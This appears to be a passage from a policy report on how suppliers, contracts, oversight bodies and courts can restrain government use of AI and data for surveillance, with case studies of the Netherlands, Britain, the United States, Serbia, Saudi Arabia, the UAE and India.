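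Leaked emails show that IBM's agents in China sold i2, its software for analysing intelligence, to the Xinjiang police and the Ministry of State Security. One agent, Landasoft, copied the software and built a predictive policing platform on it that labelled hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists, according to an AP report in MarketBeat. IBM said it had no record of a sale to the Xinjiang police and had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. Landasoft still had its copy, however, and a supplier that ends support cannot stop a customer from using software that already works on the customer's own machines.

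Much of the trade continued in 2025. Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical to Chinese police systems, and contracts to maintain software and equipment from IBM, Dell, Cisco, Oracle, Microsoft and others were common, often through third parties, Fortune (2025) reports. Phayul's *US tech giants enabled China’s surveillance of Tibetans and Uyghurs* reports that most of the companies told AP they obey export law and check their customers, and some said that others had misused older partnerships without their knowledge. The first claim may well be true, but export law forbids only certain sales, so a company can comply with it and still equip a police force that detains people for their religion.

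A government that American companies turn away can buy from Chinese ones. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and the same co-authors studied 1,636 AI export deals with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies accounted for 201 deals involving facial recognition and American companies for 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The researchers did not find the same bias in imports of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technologies.

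That fits their earlier finding that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Imports also tended to coincide with a decline in the buyers' institutions, though this doesn't show that the technology caused it. Deal counts leave out how large each deal was and how the buyer used the equipment. But the counts of 201 and 128 show that there are two large sellers, so a government refused by one could still buy from the other.

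### How much weight refusal can bear

Suppliers rarely seem to refuse governments, and the Microsoft case suggests that they tend to do so late and after publicity. Refusals may be somewhat more common than the record shows, because companies don't usually announce the sales they turn down. For example, The Next Web reports that Google dropped out of a $100 million drone swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, but this became public only in April. Still, quiet refusals would have to be very common to outweigh what AP found in China.

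A supplier's refusal delays government surveillance, probably for longer with video analysis than with text, because video needs many more chips. Control over the supply of advanced chips therefore gives the most leverage, but governments hold most of that control and use it for their own purposes. For instance, the United States attached security and reporting conditions when it approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42. Such conditions primarily protect American interests.

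Dependence on a foreign company can also harm the people it might protect. A company that can cut off service to a surveillance unit can also do so to a hospital, and its home government may order it to hand over data or end the service. Residents also cannot count on the company to side with them under pressure, since Apple accepted a state-owned operator for iCloud in China.

A country with working courts and an independent press may reasonably give up the supplier's veto to keep its records out of a foreign government's reach. Where those institutions are weak, the supplier may be the only outsider who can learn what the interior ministry is doing and make it stop, even if only for a few weeks. A programme that removes the supplier there removes a poor safeguard without replacing it.

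### Contract terms to look for

If an outside company will run any part of the system, its contract determines most of what it could do about misuse.

| Term | Wording that could restrain an agency | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Bans bulk analysis of residents' data, including purchased data and data collected for another reason | "Any lawful purpose" with no further limit |
| Audit rights | An independent auditor may inspect queries and a sample of content after a credible complaint | The supplier can look only at its own bills |
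| Suspension | The supplier may suspend one agency or function at once, and both sides must preserve the logs | Long notice, or a right for the government to overrule the supplier |
| Human rights review | Outside experts review the system before signing, and again when a new agency or data source joins | One secret review before the sale |
| Remote access | The supplier can disable a function but cannot read or copy content, and every login leaves a record | Unlimited access for the supplier, or none at all |

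Audit rights would have helped most in the Microsoft case, where the company's terms banned the use but it had no agreed way to check compliance. An independent auditor could have examined the content without giving Microsoft's staff access to it. The length of the notice period also matters. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive within days, so a clause requiring 30 days' notice would mostly give a customer time to copy its data.

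Remote access is the hardest of these terms to get right, because spies could also use the connection that lets a supplier suspend a police system, and a foreign court could order the supplier to use it. One compromise is to let the supplier suspend police and intelligence uses while guaranteeing continued service to hospitals and benefits offices on the same cloud.

An assessor should also ask what happens to a supplier that uses its rights. The contract should forbid the government from responding by cancelling unrelated work or penalising the supplier's other customers. A determined government might do so anyway, as Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic suggests. The assessor could also ask the supplier for an example of a government request it has refused, and for the records of how it handled one real complaint.

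A fully state-owned programme has no such contract, but the body that runs the cloud should have a written agreement with each agency that uses it. That agreement can include the same five terms, though they will mean little if the head of that body reports to the interior minister.

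## Testing whether oversight bodies are independent and have power

When a government owns the servers and no supplier can refuse it, it is up to domestic judges, commissioners and board members to stop misuse. Some of them can block an interception before it starts, while others can only write to a minister about it a year later. A few of them also work for the minister.

### Six questions

An independent oversight body is a court, commissioner or board outside the chain of command of the agency it reviews. Six questions show how much such a body can do.

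| Question | Why it matters | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Does its mandate cover security agencies? | They have the strongest reasons to search the data and can act on what they find | A national security exemption, or a transfer of the system to an exempt agency |
| Do agencies need its approval beforehand? | Nobody can make the police forget what they have learned | Emergency procedures, or one approval that covers millions of people |
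| Can it see the systems, logs and code? | Otherwise it relies on the agency's own description | Withheld files, trade secrets, or an overseer with no technical staff |
| Can it order a halt? | An agency can ignore advice | A long appeal, or a similar system under a new name |
| Who appoints, funds and dismisses its members? | Members who fear for their jobs or budget may go easy on the government | Dismissals, empty seats or a shrinking budget |
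| Does it publish? | Parliament, courts and reporters can act only on what they know | Late reports, or totals that leave out refusals |

An assessor should answer each question twice, once from the law and once from a real case, because the answers often differ.

The second question, on prior authorization, needs particular care with AI. Many warrant rules focus on collection because they date from a time when officers could read only a small part of what they collected, but an AI model can read all of it. A judge who approved a cable tap may never learn that the agency later ran a new program on years of stored messages, unless the law treats a new kind of analysis as a new act of surveillance.

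Chhimpa proposes an independent board for each national AI cloud, with legal power to audit algorithms, investigate data breaches and reject uses that violate basic rights. The board would publish its findings by default. It would do well on most of the six questions, but Chhimpa doesn't say who would appoint or dismiss its members. A government that controlled those decisions could undo the other safeguards.

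Existing bodies differ widely, even on paper:

| | Dutch review board and committee | UK commissioner | US privacy board | Serbian commissioner | Saudi data authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers security agencies | Yes | Yes | Counterterrorism work | Yes, including police | Broad security exceptions |
| Approves beforehand | Most intrusive powers | Most intrusive powers | No | Gives an opinion on risky systems | No |
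| Sees the systems | Yes, mainly the committee | Through inspections | Can ask for classified records | Can inspect | Runs some of them |
| Can order a halt | Yes, for many powers | Can refuse warrants | No | Yes | Mostly against companies |
| Who appoints | Government, from parliament's nominees | Prime minister, on senior judges' advice | President, with the Senate's consent | Parliament | The king |
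| Publishes | Yearly | Yearly, after government clearance | Has published major reports | Yearly | Few details |

### Binding approval in the Netherlands

Before a Dutch intelligence service can hack a phone or tap an internet cable, a minister has to approve the request. A review board, the TIB, then has to rule that the approval was lawful. Two of its three members come from the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. They check that the operation is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, that no milder method would work and that the paperwork is complete. If they rule against a request, the service may not go ahead. Approvals usually last three months, so the board reviews long operations repeatedly.

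In 2025 the board ruled on 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful (4.5%, up from 3.6% in 2024). The services revised almost 70% of those and then got approval, in some cases by proposing to use the power more narrowly. The other 60 requests, 1.3% of the total, never got approval. Some of these targeted people the services did not suspect of anything but who might have had information about a suspect.

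A final refusal rate of 1.3% could mean that the board is lenient or that the services rarely ask for anything unlawful. The rate also excludes requests the services never made because they expected a refusal. The board's reasons are more informative. In more than half of the 206 cases, it objected that the intrusion was disproportionate to the purpose, which suggests that it examines the substance of requests. But just over a quarter of the refusals of the civilian service's requests were for avoidable mistakes such as missing information.

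In an emergency, the minister can approve a request orally, and the board reviews it only after the service has begun acting on it. The services used this procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. In four cases the board ruled the use unlawful but attached no consequences.

A temporary law, in force since July 2024, has removed the need for the board's prior approval of some powers, mainly in investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. A supervisory committee, the CTIVD, now oversees those powers during and after use, and some of its decisions are binding. It doesn't approve requests in advance, so it has no refusal rate to compare with the board's. The law also lets ministers appeal against the board's rulings to the country's highest administrative court. The defence minister won one such appeal in 2025 because the board had relied on facts that turned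 out to be wrong. It is reasonable for a court to correct such mistakes, but the board, which has 17 staff and a budget of €2.15 million, now has to write much longer decisions.

The board also says it once expected to rule against an operation that had run for years. It contacted the service and suggested filing the request under the older law instead. The service did so, and the board approved it at once. The board wanted to avoid a gap in an operation that mattered for national security, but advising a service on how to get approval is an odd role for a body whose main power is to refuse it.

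The services continued to expand bulk cable interception in 2025 despite the board's criticism. They tapped more points and collected more data, most of it about people they will never investigate. The board repeated its concern that the useful results were too small to justify the intrusion. It considers this when it reviews renewals, but it has not ended the programme.

Publishing the criticism did have some effect. Dutch senators quoted the board's annual report when they questioned the minister about the growth of interception and the risks of keeping bulk data (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The board also warns of a gap in oversight because intelligence services from different countries increasingly run joint operations while their overseers barely cooperate. An assessor should therefore ask who reviews data that a national programme shares with an ally.

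### Inspections and funding in Britain

The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees about 600 public authorities, from intelligence agencies to local councils. The most intrusive warrants need a minister's signature and the approval of one of the Commissioner's judicial commissioners. The Commissioner's office (IPCO) carried out 393 inspections in 2024 and authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Many of the applications were for communications data, such as who called whom, and IPCO staff can decide these without a judge. In 2023, as in earlier years, the judicial commissioners refused few applications, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

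The commissioner also reports on errors every year. In 2024 the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency reported more errors than the year before, but none was "serious". British law counts an error as serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned, so an unlawful search that its target never noticed may not qualify. The totals also depend on agencies reporting their own mistakes, so a rise could mean worse conduct or more honest reporting.

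In 2023 the foreign secretary denied the commissioner access to certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024, but an overseer with less standing might have given up.

The home secretary funds his office and also signs many of the warrants it reviews. The office received £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4% less than the year before, although applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. It warns that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections. A government can weaken oversight by cutting its budget, without dismissing anyone or changing the law.

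The annual report also comes out late. In July 2025, the commissioner sent the 2024 edition to the prime minister, who decides whether to publish it in full. It appeared that December, almost a year after the period it covers. By then, an AI system introduced in early 2024 could have been running for nearly two years. According to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the office now has a framework for spotting AI during inspections, but the commissioner says the work demands more technical expertise.

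### Dismissals and late publication in the United States

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to review counterterrorism programmes. The board can examine secret records and publish its findings. It can't stop a programme, but its findings can still influence whether one continues. In 2014 the board concluded that the government had no adequate legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk programme. The Snowden leaks and a court ruling also contributed to that decision.

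On 21 January 2025 the White House emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that President Trump dismissed them when they did not resign. Because the chair was already leaving, the dismissals left the five-seat board with one member and no quorum. According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects, but staff could continue approved work.

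LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a district judge ruled their dismissals unlawful and ordered them reinstated. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided whether the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission.

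The Supreme Court decided in June 2026, by six votes to three, that he could. It overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling concerned a different agency, but it makes the privacy board's case much harder to win. That case was still open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board. A win would come too late for Felten, who could have stayed until January 2026 at the latest. If the board still had only one other member, LeBlanc's return would not restore the quorum of three.

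Another American oversight body, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, has binding power but works mostly in secret. Under Section 702, a surveillance law, officials can compel American technology companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. The court approves the rules for this surveillance once a year instead of approving each target. Its latest approval, given on 17 March 2026, lasts until March 2027.

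Congress then failed to renew the law, which lapsed in June (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*). The surveillance continued under the court's order. According to EPIC, a privacy group, that order is the only legal document allowing the programme to continue, and the court's opinion describes "major compliance problems".

The public has not seen the FISA Court opinion. The government missed the legal deadline for declassifying it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). The opinion was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued for its release (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). Congress was meanwhile considering whether to restore the law.

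### Data protection regulators in Serbia and Saudi Arabia

In 2019 Serbia's interior ministry began installing Huawei cameras capable of facial recognition in Belgrade, where it planned to have about 1,000. Serbian law required the ministry to assess the risks and consult the data protection commissioner first. The commissioner, Milan Marinović, found that the assessment did not meet the legal requirements, and later that the ministry still lacked a clear legal basis. The government drafted police laws that would have provided one, but withdrew them in 2021 and 2022 after rights groups objected.

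The commissioner and the campaigners delayed legal permission to match faces but did not stop the ministry from building the camera network. Installed cameras may need only a new law and some software to start identifying people. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if the police had switched the software on before the law allowed it.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) promotes AI, runs government data systems and enforces the country's personal data law. It has announced decisions against organisations that broke that law, so residents may have gained some protection from careless companies. But SDAIA answers to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and the law lets public bodies process personal data without consent for security purposes. There appears to be no public case of SDAIA stopping a security agency.

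Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes without meaningful enforcement. SDAIA's enforcement against companies seems real, but its oversight of the state is probably symbolic, because it would often have to rule against its own systems or superior.

### What courts have stopped

The clearest court victory was over SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from agencies such as the tax and benefits offices to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, and the court held that this prevented anyone from checking the model for errors or discrimination. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

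That reasoning is useful elsewhere because the judges counted the state's secrecy against it, so they did not need to inspect the code to rule against it. The ruling stopped that one system, but it did not forbid the government to link records to find fraud, and in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law on data sharing between agencies that critics call "Super SyRI".

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression by using facial recognition to find and punish him for his lone protest. The ruling did not stop this use of facial recognition in Russia, which had left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022 and passed a law against carrying out such judgments. Courts in countries that remain in the convention can still rely on the ruling.

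In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that geofence searches, which look for every phone in a given area, violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to EPIC. The invented case of the meeting in the hall depends on this kind of search. The ruling puts such searches under constitutional limits, although a judge may still be able to approve one.

### The EU's limits and the Hungarian test

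Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a national law must permit it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

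The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses only for national security. A government might therefore try to move a camera system from the police to a security service. If the police also use the system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act should apply again, but an outside body would have to discover this use.

Hungary tested these limits almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition for petty offences, including attending a banned march, which carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a march is not one of the Act's three exceptions, so live identification of people attending would be illegal.

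The dispute is over what counts as live. Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for matching, which the government could describe as a search after the event. The Act counts matching after a short delay as live, to prevent that kind of evasion, but it doesn't define how short the delay must be.

Matching that is not live falls under weaker rules for high-risk systems. These forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, which would probably still rule out identifying a whole crowd. But the rules were not yet in force in 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the ban on live identification in place. Anyone relying on the weaker rules will need to check which date now applies.

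No EU institution stopped the Hungarian rules before the Budapest march on 28 June 2025. Well over 100,000 people took part despite the police ban. In July the police said they would not penalise attendees, but prosecutors later charged the mayor, who had helped organise it. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the AI Act did, because fining 100,000 people would have been difficult and embarrassing for the police. A march of 200 people in a small town would not have had that protection.

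### Whether oversight reduces surveillance

No published study appears to have measured the effect of oversight on surveillance across countries. Such a study would be hard to do well. The Netherlands has stronger overseers than Saudi Arabia, but it also has elections, a free press and independent courts, any of which could restrain its agencies. Oversight also exposes abuse, as Estonia's access logs did, so a country with good oversight may appear to have more abuse.

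Sania and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They found that centralized systems under executive control often escape formal oversight, especially in security and military institutions. In fragmented systems, responsibility is spread so widely that it is hard to hold anyone to account. But all six systems they studied had gone into use, so the sample leaves out any that an overseer prevented. The study can therefore show how oversight fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often oversight works.

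Comparing one country before and after a change in its rules avoids some of these problems. Dutch cable interception is a rough example. Before collecting from a cable, the intelligence services take samples to see which data streams might be useful. Under the older law, they had to justify each channel they sampled. The temporary law dropped that requirement. The Dutch review board reports that, as a result, the services sampled more streams and more kinds of stream in 2025.

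This suggests that the old rule had limited how much the services sampled. But the services also had larger interception teams and faced a tense international situation, so they would probably have sampled more anyway. The example also can't show whether the extra sampling harmed anyone or helped catch more spies.

### The objection that oversight fails where people need it most

A government that jails its critics can also appoint a commissioner loyal to it, and Russia and Saudi Arabia fit this objection well. Counting a new oversight board as protection in either country would be naive.

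Many countries fall between Russia and the Netherlands, however. Serbia's commissioner could not remove the cameras, but he helped deny the ministry a legal basis for years. A delay like that gives journalists and opposition parties time to act, and it may last until an election.

Oversight also has to survive a change of government, which depends partly on what happens when the overseer can't act. After the American privacy board lost its quorum, the programmes it reviewed continued. If the Dutch review board lost all its members, the intelligence services could not lawfully use the powers that need its approval, except in emergencies, and most existing approvals would run out within three months. A government willing to break the law could ignore these limits, but it would have to do so openly. An assessor should therefore check what an agency may lawfully do once its overseer is dismissed.

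If no oversight body passes the six-question test, adding another is unlikely to help. Limiting what the agencies could misuse is better protection. The programme can keep police databases separate from health and benefits records, leave encryption keys with users, and delete location data after days instead of years. A later government could reverse all of these policies, but it could not recover data that had already been deleted.

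## Assessing three programmes: the United Arab Emirates, India and the European Union

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a huge data centre campus with American companies. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that the country's national security adviser controls, leads the work. India subsidises the use of AI chips in private data centres and already has the world's largest biometric identity system. The European Union pays for part of a network of public supercomputers.

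In the table, "documented" means a law, an official record or a detailed investigation supports the finding. "Inferred" means it follows from documented facts, but nobody has shown it happening. "Unknown" means there seems to be no public evidence either way.

| Question | UAE | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the data? | Documented: data protection law does not bind government or security bodies | Documented: the government can exempt any agency it names | Inferred: police can order a computing centre to disclose files, as they can any other holder |
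| Are databases joined? | Documented: a shared government cloud in Abu Dhabi. Unknown: whether security services can search it | Documented: one identity number across many databases, and a search grid for security agencies | Documented: border and police databases are joined, but outside the AI factories |
| How much does the compute allow? | Inferred: all text and speech, and much video | Inferred: all text and speech, with a large part of the pool | Inferred: all text in a small country, if someone approved the project |
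| What does the model suppress? | Unknown: no published audit | Unknown: no published audit | Documented: one developer's topic filter. Unknown: most other models |
| Does control follow? | Documented: spying and prison terms before the campus. Unknown: any added effect | Documented: police face matching after riots. Unknown: any role for the new chips | Unknown: no public case involves an AI factory |
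| Can suppliers refuse? | Documented: the US can let G42's chip access lapse. Inferred: little power over domestic use | Inferred: weak, since the suppliers operate under Indian law | Inferred: the centres can reject a project, but chip makers cannot see it |
| Can an outside body stop misuse? | Documented: all authority rests with the rulers | Documented: officials approve interception, and the government appoints the data regulator | Documented: independent regulators and courts, with gaps for national security |

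Adding these rows into one score would be a mistake. A shortage of chips would offset the power of police to search joined databases without a judge's approval, and an "unknown" might count as half a point when it is a reason to ask for documents.

### The United Arab Emirates

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles. The first part is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete.

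The UAE will probably spread the remaining sites around the country instead of building them on a single campus. Officials revised the plan after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

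G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and the president's brother. The company's investors include Microsoft, the American firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft also has a board seat. The man who oversees national security thus controls the company that would supply the computing power, although its investors may have some influence.

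The reported links to surveillance firms are largely through people and older companies. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleges that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported human rights abuses. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Xiao had held leadership positions at Pegasus (not the Israeli spyware of the same name), a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware maker DarkMatter. The committee wanted tighter export controls, so its letter is closer to advocacy than to an impartial finding.

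In 2019, The New York Times reported that Emirati intelligence used ToTok, a popular messaging app, to follow people's conversations and movements. Corporate records connected the app to G42. ToTok's makers denied that it was a spying tool.

#### Data and computing power

The UAE's 2021 data protection law does not apply to government bodies, or to personal data that security and judicial authorities hold. Meanwhile, records are moving onto shared systems. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's government agreed with Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud business, on a government cloud meant to handle more than 11 million interactions a day with residents and companies. In November 2026 the emirate signed agreements with OpenAI covering government services and schools, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu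 Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, counted four. No independent body could tell residents if the security services searched the records, though none of this shows that they can.

The Commerce Department announced that the campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers, which will rent it to customers across the region. Most of it is not for the Emirati state, so counting all 5 gigawatts as surveillance capacity would greatly exaggerate the danger. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every government agency to the most advanced models, so the state will probably be one of the customers.

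| Capacity | Who decides how it is used | Is it open to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud companies' space on the campus | The companies, under US customer checks | Probably, as a customer on their terms |
| G42's and Core42's own chips | A company that the national security adviser chairs | Probably, on terms nobody has published |
| Chips that government agencies buy themselves | The agency | Yes, with no outside company involved |

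The United States cleared G42 to receive 35,000 GB300-class systems in November 2025, according to The Next Web. In this report's hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 230 such chips could process all text and speech. The UAE has about 11 million residents, so the same work there would take less than 1% of G42's allowance.

Emirati developers have also published language models, including Falcon from a government research institute and Jais, an Arabic model that a G42 company helped create. Nobody seems to have published an audit of how either model answers questions about the ruling families or political prisoners. An assessor could do such an audit cheaply, since both models are free to download.

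#### The record on critics

Well before the campus, the state was imprisoning people it had spied on. In 2016 the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor received text messages carrying Israeli spyware. The authorities arrested him the next year, and he remains in prison. In 2021, under an agreement that let them avoid prosecution, three former American intelligence and military operatives admitted providing hacking services to an Emirati company.

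Trials of critics have continued. In 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents, according to *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026). *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* also reports cases of enforced disappearance and arbitrary detention. *United Arab Emirates*, part of Freedom House's survey of internet freedom, gives the country 5 out of 40 for users' rights and reports that ordinary users also face surveillance and arrest.

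The new capacity might help the police find critics they have not already identified, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

#### American conditions and Emirati overseers

The strongest outside restraint is American control of chips. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets different terms for different buyers:

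- Government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive AI chips without a licence, and the rule gives no expiry date. This does not cover state-owned corporations or agencies' contractors.
- G42 and Core42 can do the same until 6 April 2027. After that they need a new approval unless they have become American companies.
- Eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, can also receive chips without a licence.
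- Other buyers still need a licence or an approval.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. G42's executives have reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to Americans. The UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). The terms may have changed again, since *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reported a further rule in November.

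American monitoring is meant to enforce export rules, not to protect residents. G42 has agreed to build a system that lets US officials check whether anyone is using its clusters in breach of those rules, and the main worry is China. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that G42's secure environment for American technology was already running in the spring. An Emirati agency that used its own chips to read residents' messages would probably not break any of these rules. The July rule even makes agencies eligible to receive some goods that the United States restricts for crime control reasons.

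There is nobody comparable inside the country. Political parties are illegal, and all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers, according to the *United Arab Emirates* (2026) entry in Freedom House's survey of political rights. The State Security Apparatus, the domestic intelligence service, answers to the president. MENA Rights Group called it "a tool of repression against dissenting voices" in the title of a 2022 report.

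#### Verdict on the UAE

The risk to critics was already high, and the chips and cloud services available to the state probably increase it. The space that American companies rent to foreign customers is a much smaller concern.

The risk would fall most if the United States made its chip approvals conditional on a ban on mass surveillance of residents, with monitors able to check compliance. The ban would have to cover the agencies' own chips as well as G42's. Washington has shown no sign of wanting this, but it has leverage over G42 until April 2027, and no Emirati institution could impose such a limit.

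The verdict would be wrong if access logs, checked by someone the Emirati government could not dismiss, showed that security bodies could not use G42's capacity or search the government cloud. It is fair to say that the programme changes little for analysing text, because a rich state with a long history of buying spyware could always have bought 230 chips. That argument is less convincing for video, which needs thousands. An assessor who put more trust in Microsoft's board seat and the American monitors would have to explain why Microsoft or the monitors would object to something that the US government has not forbidden.

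### India

India's chips and its records about people are mostly in different places, and the records deserve more of an assessor's time.

#### Exemptions for the state

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives residents rights over their data. But section 17 lets the central government exempt any state agency it names from the act, on grounds that include national security and public order. The exemption also covers data that such an agency passes to the central government. Another clause frees anyone who processes data to prevent or investigate an offence from most of the act's duties, so police may not need to be named. The act does not require an exemption to be necessary or proportionate.

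The detailed rules, which the government issued in November 2025, allow it to demand personal data from a company for security reasons and to forbid the company to tell the person concerned. Under the timetable published then, most of the duties on companies and agencies begin only in May 2027, so in December 2026 agencies have few duties to be exempt from. However, one part of the act that took effect at once made it easier for officials to refuse freedom of information requests about named people, which may make it harder for reporters to find misuse.

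#### Aadhaar and its limits

Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The authority that runs it has issued about 1.4 billion of these numbers. Its own database also holds names, addresses, birth dates and contact details, but little else. Aadhaar matters for surveillance mainly because tax, welfare and many other databases hold the same number.

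In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the system by four votes to one, but set limits:

- The state could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but not for bank accounts or phone numbers.
- Private companies could not demand it under an ordinary contract.
- The authority could keep records of identity checks for six months, not five years.
- A mid-ranking official could no longer order disclosure for national security. The court wanted someone more senior to decide, preferably together with a judge.

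Parliament responded in 2019 by raising the official's rank to secretary, the top civil servant in a ministry, but it did not add a judge. It also let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with the customer's consent. In January 2025 the government opened the system to more private bodies, for government-approved purposes.

The six-month limit is useful because a long list of identity checks would show where a person banks, travels and collects benefits. But the limit covers only the authority's own records. Other databases still hold the number, and the judgment did nothing to separate them.

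Security agencies can also search records without going through Aadhaar, using the home ministry's National Intelligence Grid to query travel, tax, bank and telephone records that other bodies hold. In late 2025 the ministry reportedly connected the grid to the National Population Register, which has family details for about 1.19 billion people. If so, an officer could get a list of a suspect's relatives.

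#### The shared chips

The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, relies on chips supplied by private cloud companies instead of one large cluster of its own. Users apply through a government portal, and the mission pays up to 40% of the bill. By late 2025 the government counted more than 38,000 chips, and in February 2026 it announced another 20,000.

Students, researchers, start-ups, smaller companies and government bodies can apply to use the pool. No public rule seems to exclude police forces, which are government bodies, but there is no public record of one using it. The mission's data platform is meant for non-personal datasets, such as speech recordings and farm statistics, so a police force would have to bring its own records.

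A system that transcribed and summarised everything Indians write and say would be hard to hide. India has about a billion adults, a hundred times as many as the invented country, so the system would need about 23,000 chips from companies that serve thousands of other customers. The police of a single Indian state could run a much smaller system without attracting attention.

#### Domestic models

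The British policy institute Chatham House says India's AI aims mainly concern healthcare, farming and the country's many languages. In April 2025 the mission chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave the company access to 4,096 chips. The mission later backed others, including BharatGen, a university-led project.

No published audit appears to test what these models leave out about Indian politics, but the government's reaction to Google's chatbot Gemini in early 2024 is a reason to run one. After Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. Days later the technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, then withdrew the demand within two weeks after the industry complained. The episode shows that officials were sensitive about such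 answers, but also that companies and critics could still make the government back down.

Under a 2025 agreement, Sarvam also supplies the Aadhaar authority with AI that talks to residents about their enrolment and warns them of suspicious identity checks. The software runs inside the authority's building with no outside connection. This protects residents' data from the company, but it also means Sarvam would learn little if the authority used the software for something else.

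#### From identification to arrest

After deadly riots in Delhi in 2020, Home Minister Amit Shah told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people by matching their faces with voter and driving licence records. He said the police had not used Aadhaar. These searches came four years before the IndiaAI Mission, and they are good evidence that Indian police will search databases built for other purposes. Many of the people identified may have committed serious crimes, but the public can't tell how many matches were wrong.

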